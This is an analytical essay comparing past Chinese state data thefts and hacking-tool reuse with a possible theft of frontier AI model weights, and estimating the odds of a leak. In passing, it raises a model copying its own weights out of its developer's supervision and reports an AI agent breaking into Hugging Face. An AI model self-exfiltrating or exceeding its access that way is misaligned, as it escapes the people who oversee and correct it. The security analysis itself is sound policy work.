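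The second seller, ChinaBob, offered files from companies said to be behind Salt Typhoon, the group that broke into American telephone networks. Researchers believe the MSS controls the group. The samples included personal details of 15 supposed employees and a list of payments to three small companies. One of the buyers was a PLA unit. SpyCloud compared the employees' details with other leaked data and found that they generally matched, which suggests the people are real but not that they are hackers. The US government had already sanctioned one of the three companies over Salt Typhoon.

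ChinaBob also advertised the settings and passwords of 242 hacked routers, the devices that direct traffic around a network, and posted the full settings of one. Unlike the i-Soon and VenusTech leaks, this offer included something the hackers would have taken from their victims. SpyCloud checked 12 addresses from the sample. Six belonged to internet-facing Cisco equipment, which Salt Typhoon is known to attack, and three others showed signs of a break-in. That does not prove who hacked them. If the sample is genuine, a small part of what a Chinese state group stole did surface, because somebody got hold of its suppliers' files.

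### The Knownsec mix-up

News reports in November 2025 seemed to describe a much bigger leak of the same kind. Someone had put more than 12,000 internal documents from Knownsec, a Beijing security company, on GitHub, but they disappeared before many people could download them. According to Risky Bulletin's *Another Chinese security firm has its data leaked*, the company had a list of 80 targets, and the stolen data it held allegedly included 95 gigabytes of Indian immigration records, 3 terabytes of LG U Plus call logs and 459 gigabytes of Taiwanese road data.

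Those are i-Soon's figures from 21 months earlier, including the number of targets. It is far more likely that somebody confused the two leaks and others repeated the mistake than that two contractors bought or stole the same three databases.

Two reports based on the Knownsec documents list Indian data, but neither mentions immigration records. StealthMole's *KnownSec Leak* (2025) found one Indian entry in the list of datasets it reviewed, with 5,649 records and the label "shoppingmessage". DomainTools' *THE KNOWNSEC LEAK* (2026), which worked from 65 page images, lists several more, covering Facebook users, telephone subscribers, insurance customers and motor vehicle buyers. The claim that Knownsec had the immigration records is therefore probably false, and it should not count as a second case of a contractor losing control of that database.

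The datasets that Knownsec does seem to have owned included passwords for Taiwanese Yahoo accounts, LinkedIn data from Brazil and South Africa, and records of Chinese rail passengers and bank customers. DomainTools concluded that the company had bought or gathered some of its collection from criminal markets. If so, data also flows from criminals to the Chinese state's contractors. An American's details on a contractor's server would then be poor evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen them.

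As with i-Soon, the Knownsec leak revealed the datasets' names and the kinds of information in them, but published accounts do not describe a release of the records themselves. DomainTools lists nothing named after OPM, Anthem, Marriott or Equifax. Because DomainTools had seen only a very small part of the leak, this is only slight evidence that Knownsec never had their data.

### How well do Chinese agencies guard bulk data?

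A government agency may not guard a database any better than a contractor with unhappy staff. In 2022 an account called ChinaDan offered a Shanghai police database for sale on the criminal forum BreachForums, and the offer was for the database itself rather than contracts describing it. According to SpyCloud, the name of ChinaBob, a later seller, recalls ChinaDan's.

Other personal data on Chinese citizens is easy to find. Chinese-speaking criminals run searchable collections of leaked and stolen records, and SpyCloud used several of them to check the names, identity numbers and telephone numbers in ChinaBob's samples. Foreign researchers could therefore look up suspected Chinese state hackers in data that criminals had taken from Chinese sources. Much of that data may have come from companies, where an employee with ordinary access could supply these records as easily as a hacker could.

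This is good evidence that Chinese institutions sometimes protect bulk data badly, but weaker evidence about OPM's files. Police records are useful only if many officers can search them every day, and each of those officers is a possible leak. The MSS could put a foreign database on an isolated network and let a small team use it, though whether it did so is unknown. Officials told Foreign Policy that Chinese technology companies had helped to organise the OPM data, which would be a much less careful arrangement.

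### Did China give OPM data to Russia?

There is only one reported case of China passing information from the four databases to another country. Foreign Policy reported that US officials had concluded that Russian intelligence had identified some of the CIA officers working under diplomatic cover at the US embassy in Moscow. The Russians had probably noticed that the undercover officers received their salaries differently from real State Department employees. Officials thought that this insight might have come from OPM data that China had shared with Russia.

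The claim depends on two uncertain steps, and no document or named official supports either. The officials thought it likely that Russia had used the payroll clue, and possible that the clue came from OPM's files through China. Russian counterintelligence also has many other ways to study Americans at the embassy in Moscow, and could have stolen payroll information itself.

Still, the idea is plausible, because other American adversaries seem to have shared this sort of secret before. According to the same article, the flaw in the CIA's communications system that helped China destroy the agency's network of sources was first discovered in Iran, which probably told China about it.

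China could have helped Russia without giving it the files, by explaining the payroll difference or by checking a list of embassy staff and sending back the suspicious names. Giving Russia a full copy would have been riskier, because China could not have controlled what happened to it in Moscow. Russia's security service had allegedly relied on a wanted cybercriminal to break into Yahoo, and its hackers might have used millions of Americans' records for their own purposes.

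Neither kind of sharing would show up on a criminal market, so the reported transfer is consistent with the lack of public sightings. The evidence doesn't show that only China has the OPM data.

### Have later bulk thefts surfaced?

The most obvious recent comparison is Salt Typhoon's intrusions into American telephone companies, which investigators discovered in late 2024. Call records show who speaks to whom and, like OPM's files, are valuable to spies and hard to replace.

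ChinaBob's offer in May 2025 is an unusually good place to look for Americans' call records, because the seller claimed to have "first-hand data" from the hackers' own companies. The seller advertised employees' details, financial records, router settings and private chats, but not call records, and none of the samples that SpyCloud described contained any. A seller who had call records would have had good reason to advertise them, since they would have been worth far more than a list of staff.

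This suggests that the seller did not have the call records, but it is very little evidence about whether anyone else did. The supplier companies may have given customers a way into the telephone networks without ever storing the records themselves, or they may have stored them somewhere the seller could not reach. One advertisement also cannot rule out a private sale or a leak by somebody else. Even a thorough search that found nothing would be fairly weak evidence, because only about two years have passed since the discovery, and the criminals who are said to have stolen Yahoo's data kept it hidden for three.

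The South Korean call logs listed in i-Soon's spreadsheet are an older case. Outsiders learned from the i-Soon leak that the contractor had held the logs, and how large they were, but the leak didn't make the logs public. Without it, people outside the company and its customers might still not know that anyone in China had them.

### Does it matter who the thief was?

These cases differ in who stole the data and how many organisations or people then held it, and both affect the chance of a leak.

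| Case | Thief or original owner | Known or suspected custodians | What got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax | Four soldiers, according to prosecutors | A PLA institute; others unknown | Nothing confirmed |
| Yin and Zhou | Hackers working with a broker | The conspirators, i-Soon and various customers | Stolen data and network access, sold privately |
| i-Soon | Contractor | The company and some of its state customers | Contracts, chats and lists of targets |
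| VenusTech | Contractor | The company and its customers | Screenshots of contracts and prices |
| Salt Typhoon's suppliers | Companies thought to work for the MSS | At least three companies and their customers | Staff details, payments and some router settings |
| Knownsec | Contractor that also collected other people's leaks | The company and perhaps its customers | Internal documents and names of datasets |
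| Shanghai police | The police, as owner of the records | The police | A database offered for sale |
| OPM data in Moscow | Hackers linked to China | Chinese intelligence and possibly Russia | Perhaps a clue to CIA officers' identities |

The hackers who sold to outside customers were in business for themselves. No one has publicly accused the soldiers charged with the Equifax theft of doing the same. This fits the idea that salaried soldiers have fewer chances to sell than brokers do, although a soldier's private sale would be at least as hard to discover. The comparison is less reassuring for the OPM and Anthem thefts, because nobody outside government knows whether those hackers were officers or contractors.

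The number of custodians may matter even more. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each organisation with a full copy has a 2% chance of leaking it in any given year, and that the leaks are independent of one another. The chance of at least one leak among *n* custodians over *t* years is

1 − 0.98^(*n* × *t*).

The chance of a leak over ten years is about 18% with one custodian and about 87% with ten. Real leaks are not independent, since these companies poach one another's staff and tools, but the risk still rises quickly as more custodians hold copies.

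OPM's background files have almost certainly not leaked publicly in full since hackers took them in 2014. If Chinese intelligence did pass the data to several technology companies, those companies either worked on it without keeping full copies or guarded it far better than i-Soon guarded its contracts.

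## How do stolen model weights differ from stolen personal records?

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier AI model (one of the most capable models of its day), so there is no direct evidence of what a state would do with them. The four breaches can indicate this only as far as weights resemble personal records, and for some thieves weights are more like stolen blueprints or hacking tools.

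### The public record on weight theft

The closest thing to an official accusation of weight theft is Vice President JD Vance's remark in Paris in 2025 that authoritarian regimes "have stolen and used AI" for military, intelligence and surveillance purposes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, quoted him in a statement on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The quoted words do not mention weights, and Vance could have meant code, designs or abilities copied from a model.

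In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. The newspaper's sources did not describe a theft, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic objected that the research institute RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But the company had already acknowledged in August that its safeguards were not designed to stop the most capable state attackers.

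A theft could also have happened without anyone noticing. OPM had an intruder in its network for about 20 months before anyone warned it. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had been using its models without permission. For about two weeks they had access to Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took any weights. The contractors had an API key, a password that let them send questions to the models and read the answers, but the weights stayed on servers they could not reach. Still, if it took a tip to expose people who were openly using the model, a careful thief who copied the weights once might stay hidden for much longer.

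Model weights have leaked before, though not through state hackers as far as anyone knows. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Neither model was the best of its time, but the Mistral leak, and probably the LLaMA one, took only one person among the outsiders trusted with a copy.

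### Who would want a stolen model?

Some obvious reasons to steal weights are weak. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and informal post, doubts that a thief could make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because serving many customers takes many specialised chips and a country such as Russia could not match OpenAI's prices. This argument is less convincing for China, where AI companies already run their own models for customers around the world. Americans have begun to use some of those models because they are cheaper, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), an AP story published by ABC News. A Chinese company could probably run a stolen model at a competitive price too, but if it sold access openly, the original developer could buy access and examine the model.

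Banerjee also thinks a rival company would learn little from the weights about how to build the next model. The weights reveal the stolen model's structure but not the training methods, which are often the more valuable secret. The exception is a model trained on its developer's internal documents, since a thief might be able to get those secrets by asking the model for them.

The stronger motives for theft depend on the thief. An intelligence service or an army could retrain a stolen model to remove its safety restrictions, then use it for mass surveillance or weapons development. A country behind in AI might steal a model that the developer uses internally but has not released, so its own researchers could work faster. Banerjee rates this motive highly if the model speeds up research a great deal. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed one such model, "Model 2", which its staff used heavily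 for coding and other work, and said it had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Unreleased models also tempt spies because they could help break encryption. In December, ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reported that such models had found flaws in some of the mathematics that keeps online information private. An intelligence service that stole one could use it to look for more flaws and read other people's messages. The service would lose much of the benefit as soon as anyone found out and changed the encryption.

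A thief might instead sell the weights to another government. Banerjee suggests that some countries would pay more than $100 million, which is over 300 times what each of the three reported buyers paid for Yahoo's database. An i-Soon hacker on $1,000 a month would need more than 8,000 years to earn that much. But Banerjee doubts there are many buyers. A buyer would need enough chips to run the model, and if free open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, the stolen model's advantage would be brief.

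Two of the motives on Banerjee's list would make secrecy much less likely or put it outside the thief's control. Activists who believe AI should be free for everyone might publish the weights on principle. The thief might also be a future model that copied its own weights to computers where its developer could not supervise it.

Banerjee thinks a state would be unlikely to publish a stolen model, because it would suffer diplomatically once the world knew about the theft. This is a good reason for caution only if the victim can tell which state was responsible. A government could publish the file anonymously through a front. The developer would recognise its model but might have no proof of who took it.

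### How the two kinds of file compare

Stolen model weights are easier to use heavily in secret than stolen personal records. China can search the OPM files without anyone noticing, but to act on a match it usually has to do something that an American might see, such as following a CIA officer from an airport. If the MSS ran a stolen model offline to translate intercepted messages, the developer would see no sign of it. If the MSS used the model to find flaws in software, the victims of the resulting attacks would see the intruders but would have no easy way to tell that the intruders had used a stolen model.

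Publication, by contrast, would be easier to recognise. A small extract from the Equifax file could go unrecognised among other stolen records, but nobody can usefully sell a small piece of a model. A developer that obtained a copy of the whole file could compare the weights with its own. If the thief offered access to the model without publishing the file, the developer might still be able to test it. Banerjee describes one method, in which the developer trains its model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase and later tries the passphrase on the suspected copy. The thief could try to remove the response by further training, but would first have to suspect that it was there.

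The risk that someone would recognize stolen weights gives a state another reason to keep them secret. It also means that if nobody has found a frontier model's weights on the open internet, they are very probably not there.

The largest difference is that model weights lose their value faster. Much of the stolen personal data will stay useful for decades, but a model becomes less valuable as newer ones catch up. Suppose hackers steal a model three months before its release, and a free open-weight model matches it six months after its release. For those nine months, the thief has a better model than anyone can download. After that, the thief would lose much less if the stolen weights leaked.

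Because stolen weights have a short useful life, the thief has reason to use them quickly and widely, which probably means more people and more copies. But the copies also have less time to leak. At the 2% yearly risk per custodian in the earlier illustration, the chance of a leak among ten custodians would be about 14% over nine months, compared with 87% over ten years. A state might therefore share stolen weights freely and still keep them secret for as long as it mattered.

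A thief also has a reason to stay silent after the stolen model is out of date, even if it is nearly worthless by then. The developer will soon have a better one, and the thief may want to steal that too. Banerjee notes that a company might tighten its security so much after a theft that the attackers get only one chance. The value of VenusTech's apparent contract for monthly deliveries of South Korean emails likewise depended on continued access.

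Whether a holder of stolen data loses when others get a copy depends on who the holder is. If China gave OPM's files to Russia, the files would be as useful to China as before, as long as the Russians kept quiet. An AI company with a stolen model would lose its advantage over any competitor that obtained the same one. A ministry that wanted to help the whole Chinese AI industry would gain from each additional Chinese company that could use the model, but it would still want to keep the weights from other countries and the public. It could do both for a while, but each company that received the weights would be another possible source of a leak.

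Weights also take more equipment and expertise to use than personal records do. A small team could search a list of 22 million people on ordinary computers. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would be easy to store because it takes up one terabyte, a third of the size of the South Korean call logs on i-Soon's list. But to run the model, the thief would have to load it into the memory of AI chips, which would take at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Serving thousands of users would take many times more. In China, most of the people with that many chips and the skill to use them work for technology companies, so the MSS might need their help.

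However, people can use a model without having a copy of its weights, as Anthropic's contractors did with Mythos Preview. Ten thousand officials could type questions into a stolen model in one data centre while only a few engineers had access to the weights.

| | Personal records | Model weights | Effect of the difference on secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What use reveals | Targets may notice that spies recognise them | Little, if the thief runs the model privately | More likely |
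| Loss of value | Slow for identities and fingerprints | Months or a few years | Less need for lasting secrecy, unless the thief wants to steal again |
| Loss when others have a copy | Small, if they keep quiet | Large for a company, smaller for a ministry helping a whole industry | Depends on the holder |
| People who must handle it | A small team of analysts | Engineers with many AI chips | Less likely |
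| Who wants it | Spies and fraudsters | Spies, armies, AI companies and activists | Less likely |
| Recognising the source | Hard for a small extract | Fairly easy for a published file | More likely |

Some of these differences make stolen weights more likely to stay secret, while others make a leak more likely. Secrecy is most plausible if an intelligence service runs the model on its own computers. The strongest reason to expect a leak is that many companies and private people would like a copy.

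### Industrial secrets

AI companies are the most obvious customers for stolen weights, so industrial espionage is a closer precedent than the theft of hotel bookings. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Ding Xiaoyang* (2021) charges three MSS officers and a hacker over one such operation. The ministry's branch in the southern province of Hainan allegedly set up a technology company, Hainan Xiandun, as a front in 2011. Prosecutors say its hackers broke into companies, universities and government offices, or tried to, in at least 12 countries. They allegedly stole technology for submersibles and self-driving vehicles, chemical formulas and methods of genetic sequencing, and targeted research on vaccines and treatments for Ebola.

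According to the indictment, the intended beneficiaries of the thefts included state-owned enterprises in the railway and shipbuilding industries, and both state-sponsored and private drug companies. Between 2012 and 2017 Ding Xiaoyang, one of the three officers, kept in contact with research institutes at a state-owned shipbuilder that designed conventional and nuclear submarines. An intelligence officer would need contacts like these to pass secrets to industry, but they don't prove that stolen files reached the designers, and no court has tested the charges. Hackers also took data from foreign governments, sometimes to help Chinese state companies win contracts in those countries.

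None of these users had a reason to sell the secrets. A shipbuilder that obtains an American design wants to build a better ship, and selling the design would only help its competitors. Someone watching criminal forums for submarine technology could have found nothing for years while Chinese engineers were using it. Secrets stolen this way normally didn't surface, even though they had left the ministry that stole them.

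Prosecutors also say that the hackers hid some of the stolen data inside other files and stored those files on GitHub, an American website where programmers share code. Copies of the secrets were therefore on an American company's servers, but they did not surface in any useful sense because nobody who saw the files would have known what they contained.

If the MSS stole a frontier model for China's AI industry, it could follow the same route and give the weights to one or more companies. Their engineers could use the model to write code, run experiments and produce training material for their own models. They could do this much sooner than a shipyard could use a blueprint, because a stolen model works as soon as someone loads it onto suitable chips. Foreign Policy's sources said that Chinese technology companies had helped process the OPM files, so the ministry may already have a channel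 to such companies.

One weakness of the comparison is that the evidence on Hainan Xiandun concerns companies that mostly make physical products or drugs. AI companies sell to customers abroad, so they have more to lose if someone reveals the theft, and their engineers often change employers, so more people could reveal it. An AI company might decide that a stolen file from its own government is too dangerous to accept.

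### Hacking tools

Chinese groups have also obtained American hacking tools, which resemble model weights in other ways. Both are files that do work for whoever has them, and both go out of date. Two security firms have traced what happened to such tools.

In 2019 Symantec reported that a Chinese espionage group it called Buckeye had used versions of the Equation Group's tools from March 2016 onwards. Researchers widely believe that the Equation Group is part of the US National Security Agency. In April 2017, 13 months after Buckeye's first known use, someone calling themselves the Shadow Brokers published a large collection of the Equation Group's tools. Nobody has publicly established who they were. In 2021 Check Point concluded that another Chinese group, APT31, had copied a different Equation Group tool by 2014 and used its own version from at least 2015 until Microsoft fixed the underlying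 flaw in March 2017. In 2024 American prosecutors accused members of APT31 of working for the MSS.

In both cases the Chinese hackers apparently spent a year or more using the hacking tools they had, and did not publish them. A hacking tool works best while the victims do not know about the weakness it exploits, so publishing it or selling it widely would have ruined it. The same reasoning would apply to a stolen model that had found weaknesses in encryption.

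But the hackers may not have stolen the files from the agency's own computers. Symantec thought that Buckeye had probably reconstructed the tools after observing an American attack, and Check Point suggested that APT31 might have captured its tool in a similar way. Anyone who uses a hacking tool sends at least part of it to the target's network, where defenders may find it. A spy service that uses a stolen model for hacking sends only what the model has written and keeps the weights on its own computers, so it could use the model every day without giving anyone the means to copy it. A state could therefore probably keep weights to itself for longer than these cases suggest.

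They also show that a state cannot keep a stolen secret by itself if someone else still has a copy. The Chinese groups lost their advantage when the Shadow Brokers published the tools, and within three months other hackers had used the published material in WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging cyberattacks on record. Anyone who steals a frontier model's weights faces the same risk. The developer still has the weights, so an employee or another thief could leak them, however carefully the first thief guards its copy.

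As with OPM, selection bias is a problem here. Researchers could compare Buckeye's tools with the American originals because the Shadow Brokers had published the originals. Without that publication, Buckeye's reuse might still be unknown. Chinese groups may have covertly reused American tools in other cases that were never discovered, and those would be even stronger precedents for secrecy.

### Distillation

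A company can acquire some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, it sends the model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Disputes arise when a company does it to a competitor's model against the competitor's rules. The number of answers need not be enormous. Anthropic internally counts an attack as successful if it involves at least roughly 10,000 transcripts and a real improvement in dangerous or valuable skills, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's summary of the company's document.

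On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on a very large scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) states that since at least late 2024 the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, in millions of exchanges. It says they sent requests through cloud providers and a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations" to get around American companies' ban on users in China. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When one route was blocked, software automatically switched to another.

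All six companies have published the weights of at least some of their models.

| Company | What the agencies say it copied | Examples of its open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reasoning and specialised skills from Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models, for R1 and V3 | R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3, and from GPT-4o for Kimi K2 | Kimi K2 |
| Alibaba | Software engineering and customer-service skills from Claude and GPT-5 | Many of the Qwen models |
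| MiniMax | Reasoning and software engineering from Claude and Gemini models, for M2 | M2 |
| StepFun | Coding and agentic skills from Claude and GPT-5 models, for Step 4 | Step 3 |
| Z.AI | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, and data from Claude Opus | GLM-5.2 |

The advisory is specific, but outsiders cannot check most of it, and some of its details are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek copied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But Anthropic did not release Sonnet 4.5 until late September 2025, long after DeepSeek published the first versions of both models. DeepSeek may have used the newer American models for later updates, in which case the dates are wrong but the accusation could still be right. The list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had given away.

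Anthropic supported the agencies' account two days after the advisory, when it said it had disrupted attempts by Chinese AI companies to extract and replicate Claude's capabilities, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic can see the requests that reach its servers, so it is well placed to detect such attempts, although it also competes with the companies it accused. It is very likely that Chinese companies distilled American models, but it is much less certain how much distillation contributed to their own models. The agencies call distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy, which is a stronger claim than saying that it happened.

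The advisory is more cautious about the government's role, describing the companies as acting "likely with Chinese government awareness". A government can be aware of something without ordering it, and the advisory's summary does not accuse any ministry of directing the campaigns. The companies had their own commercial reasons to copy American models.

China rejected the accusation the next day. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning urged the United States not to make unfounded accusations or smear China. She said that China's progress in AI came from self-reliance and had also benefited from open cooperation, according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). Four of the companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, did not immediately respond to AP's request for comment. By 18 September, China was also warning of "countermeasures" if the United States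 tried to constrain Chinese models, Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, correctly pointed out that Mao had not disputed any of the claims about particular companies or the account of how they routed their requests. But this is poor evidence of guilt, because Chinese spokespeople gave equally general answers about Marriott and Equifax, and would probably do so whether or not an accusation was correct.

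### How copied abilities become public

Distillation matters here because it can produce weights that anyone may download. The Chinese company trains a new model on the American model's answers and owns the new weights. It can publish them for the same reasons it publishes other models, such as attracting programmers and customers, and nobody can recall them once they are online. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites researchers who think China's embrace of open-weight models is helping it close the gap with the United States.

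Distillation does not copy the American model's weights. If the developer compared the published weights with its own, they would not match. A secret passphrase would probably not identify the model either, because the copied conversations are unlikely to include the response to it. The Chinese company can deny stealing anything, and it would be right in the sense that it took no file. Publishing a distilled model therefore carries much less diplomatic risk than publishing a stolen one.

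Abilities that spread this way can help anyone, including Americans. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 an out-of-control OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, an American website that hosts AI models, and that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 helped contain the intrusion. Criminals can download the same model weights.

Distillation makes an imperfect copy of a model. The copy learns from the original's answers and may be much worse at anything they didn't cover. But the advisory describes companies trying to take the best abilities of each American model, and a company that combined these with good research of its own could overtake any one of those models in some areas. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, therefore overstated the case when he argued in September that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can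 never get ahead of us". Still, a company that relied entirely on distillation would usually have to wait until an American model was available to customers before it could copy it.

Stealing a model's weights becomes more attractive as developers make distillation harder, for example by checking customers' identities and hiding the model's full reasoning. Anthropic drew that conclusion in its August report. A company that had the weights could ask the model as many questions as it liked and read all of its reasoning, with no risk of having its account blocked.

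The MSS could also give stolen weights to a Chinese company, which could use them to generate millions of answers, train an open-weight model on those answers, and publish it. Outsiders would see a strong new Chinese model that behaved somewhat like Claude or GPT. Many companies already seem to distil American models through ordinary access, so the resemblance would not show that anyone had stolen weights. Public accusations of distillation would even give the company an explanation that sounded less serious than theft.

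### Which precedent fits which thief?

The same stolen model could have very different histories in different hands.

| Who has the weights, or copies the model | Closest precedent | What happened to the material in that case |
|---|---|---|
| A spy service that uses the model itself | The four databases and the Equation Group's tools | No confirmed leak of the databases; Chinese groups used the tools covertly until someone else published them |
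| A spy service that steals for AI companies | Hainan Xiandun | Intended for chosen companies, with no sign of a market |
| A contractor with several customers | Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai | Private sales, some to customers without known state ties |
| An AI company with ordinary access to the model | Distillation by the six companies | Copied abilities, some of them probably in published models |
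| An activist or a careless insider | LLaMA and Mistral | Weights online in full |

The thefts of OPM's and other databases are the best guide to what would happen if an intelligence service stole a model for spying, especially an unreleased model that could break encryption. The service would have a lot to lose from exposure, and it could use the weights while giving only a few people access to them. Anthropic has argued that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given only to the PLA and the MSS. A stolen model that only they held would be just as hard for outsiders to detect.

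For most other models, industrial espionage seems the better guide to China's behaviour. Several Chinese companies could use a frontier model immediately, whereas few had a legitimate business use for Americans' clearance files. The government would have good reason to share the weights with at least one company that could use them. The stolen weights might then stay as well hidden as the OPM records, while much of the model's capability reappeared in a Chinese model that anyone could download.

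## What should we expect if a state steals model weights?

If a Chinese intelligence service stole a frontier model for its own use, the public would probably never see the weights. A contractor would be more likely to let a copy leak. An AI company with state backing would probably hide the weights too, but it might well release a new model that relied heavily on them. The four databases provide some evidence for the forecast about the intelligence service, though a decade without a leak is weaker evidence of low risk than one might think.

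### How much does the silence limit the risk?

A leak could have been quite likely for each of the four databases and still not have happened, just as someone can roll a die four times without getting a six. Under the "rule of three" in statistics, an event that has not happened in *N* independent trials probably has a chance of no more than about 3/*N* per trial.

To see why, suppose a stolen database has a chance *h* of leaking in any given year. The chance that it stays secret for *N* years is (1 − *h*)^*N*. The rule finds the value of *h* at which such a long silence would happen only 5% of the time:

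(1 − *h*)^*N* = 0.05, so *h* ≈ 3/*N*.

The true risk could be far lower than this. It could also be higher, but then at least one of the stolen databases would probably have surfaced.

A trial here is one stolen database held by the thief for one year. The count for Marriott starts on the date the company announced the breach, because the public does not know when the hackers copied the records.

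| Database | Counted from | Years to December 2026 | Years to February 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPM | July 2014 | 12.4 | 5.6 |
| Anthem | January 2015 | 11.9 | 5.1 |
| Equifax | July 2017 | 9.4 | 2.6 |
| Marriott | November 2018 | 8.0 | 1.2 |
| Total | | About 42 | About 14.5 |

With 42 years of silence, the yearly risk could be as high as 3/42, or about 7%, and the two-year risk as high as 13%. The shorter count, which stops when AP reported the last known search of criminal markets, is 14.5 years, so the yearly risk could be as high as 3/14.5, or about 21%. The rule slightly overstates the limit when *N* is this small. The exact limit is 19% a year, or 34% over two years.

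The longer count is fair for the publication of a whole database, because that would have made the news even if nobody had searched for it. The shorter count is safer for sales. The main worry with model weights is that someone will publish the file, so 7% is the more relevant limit.

The 7% figure is only an illustration, because the four cases are a poor sample. Some were attributed to China partly because the data never surfaced, and a single policy in Beijing could explain why none of the four databases did. If the four count as one case lasting 12.4 years, the upper limit rises to about 24% a year. The risk may also be highest soon after a theft, when the most people are handling the file, and those early months matter most for a model.

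The chance of a leak also grows with the number of custodians. For *n* custodians over *t* years, the earlier formula, with *h* in place of 2%, becomes

1 − (1 − *h*)^(*nt*).

| Yearly risk per custodian | One custodian, two years | Three custodians, two years | Ten custodians, two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (the earlier illustration) | 4% | 11% | 33% |
| 6.9% (limit from 42 years) | 13% | 35% | 76% |
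| 18.7% (limit from 14.5 years) | 34% | 71% | 98% |

The lower two rows assume each stolen database had only one custodian. If three organisations had copies of each, the 42 years of silence would cover 126 custodian-years, and the limit for each custodian would fall to about 2.4% a year. The silence is therefore more reassuring if China shared the files widely at home.

Sella Nevo, who directs a research centre at RAND, made a similar calculation about AI companies in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He imagined a chief executive who is 98% confident in each of 50 employees. If all 50 can read the weights, the chance that none leaks them is 0.98^50, or a little over a third. The same arithmetic applies to the staff of a state that steals the weights, but only to the few who can copy the file. A Chinese engineer who leaked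 a state secret would also risk far more than dismissal.

### What have others predicted?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published forecast of such a theft. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. China's leaders believe they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, so they have to choose between taking the current model and waiting for a better one. In February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which OpenBrain has kept for its own research. An AI system monitoring OpenBrain's network detects the transfer, and the company tells the White House.

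In the scenario, China keeps Agent-2 to itself. DeepCent runs it in a heavily guarded development zone with no outside network connections, and American cyberattacks on the project do little immediate damage. Russia separately tries to steal the model and fails.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, explains why China would become more secretive. While Chinese companies are well behind, they gain more from sharing ideas than from hiding them. Once a stolen model has brought them close to the leading companies, they have more to lose and more reason to fear sabotage. Dean expects the leading projects in both countries to cut the number of people with access to their main technical secrets to between 100 and 300, and later to fewer than 100.

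This is plausible, but it depends on the Chinese government merging its best AI researchers into one project, which in the scenario begins in mid-2026. The six Chinese companies that American agencies accused of distillation in September 2026 were still separate. If several of them received a stolen model, it would have more custodians than in the scenario, with less control over each. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* also has China stealing Agent-2, but it comes from the same group of forecasters, so it adds little independent support.

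The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares stolen weights with open-weight models and warns that they could carry similar risks without any of the mitigations. The comparison is right about what a thief could do, since nobody would be monitoring the model's use or enforcing its restrictions. But anyone, including a criminal, can download an open-weight model, whereas a government that stole one might keep it to itself.

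RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) noted that at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked "irreversibly", referring to LLaMA and arguably also to Mistral's model. Those leaks are weak evidence about what a state would do with stolen weights, because people trusted with a copy seem to have leaked both models.

### A theft by an intelligence or military unit

An intelligence service that wanted a model for spying or hacking would need few copies. It might keep one on the computers that run the model and a backup elsewhere, perhaps with help from a technology company. That suggests one to three custodians.

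An intelligence service that stole model weights could probably guard them better than the company they came from. RAND pointed out that AI companies usually have to keep their models available to customers online, which limits how well they can isolate the weights. A ministry with a few hundred analysts could keep the model in a building with no outside network connection.

A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It compares weights with the techniques researchers use to build models. Weights can be kept on a few secured servers, while techniques are scattered through code, messages and people's memories. Strong protection for the techniques would require isolated facilities, government-style vetting and limits on travel. These rules would make an AI company much harder to run, but intelligence services already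 work under similar ones.

A reasonable estimate is therefore a 5% chance that the weights become available for anyone to download within two years. Outsiders would probably see nothing, or at most an improvement in Chinese hacking that could have many other causes.

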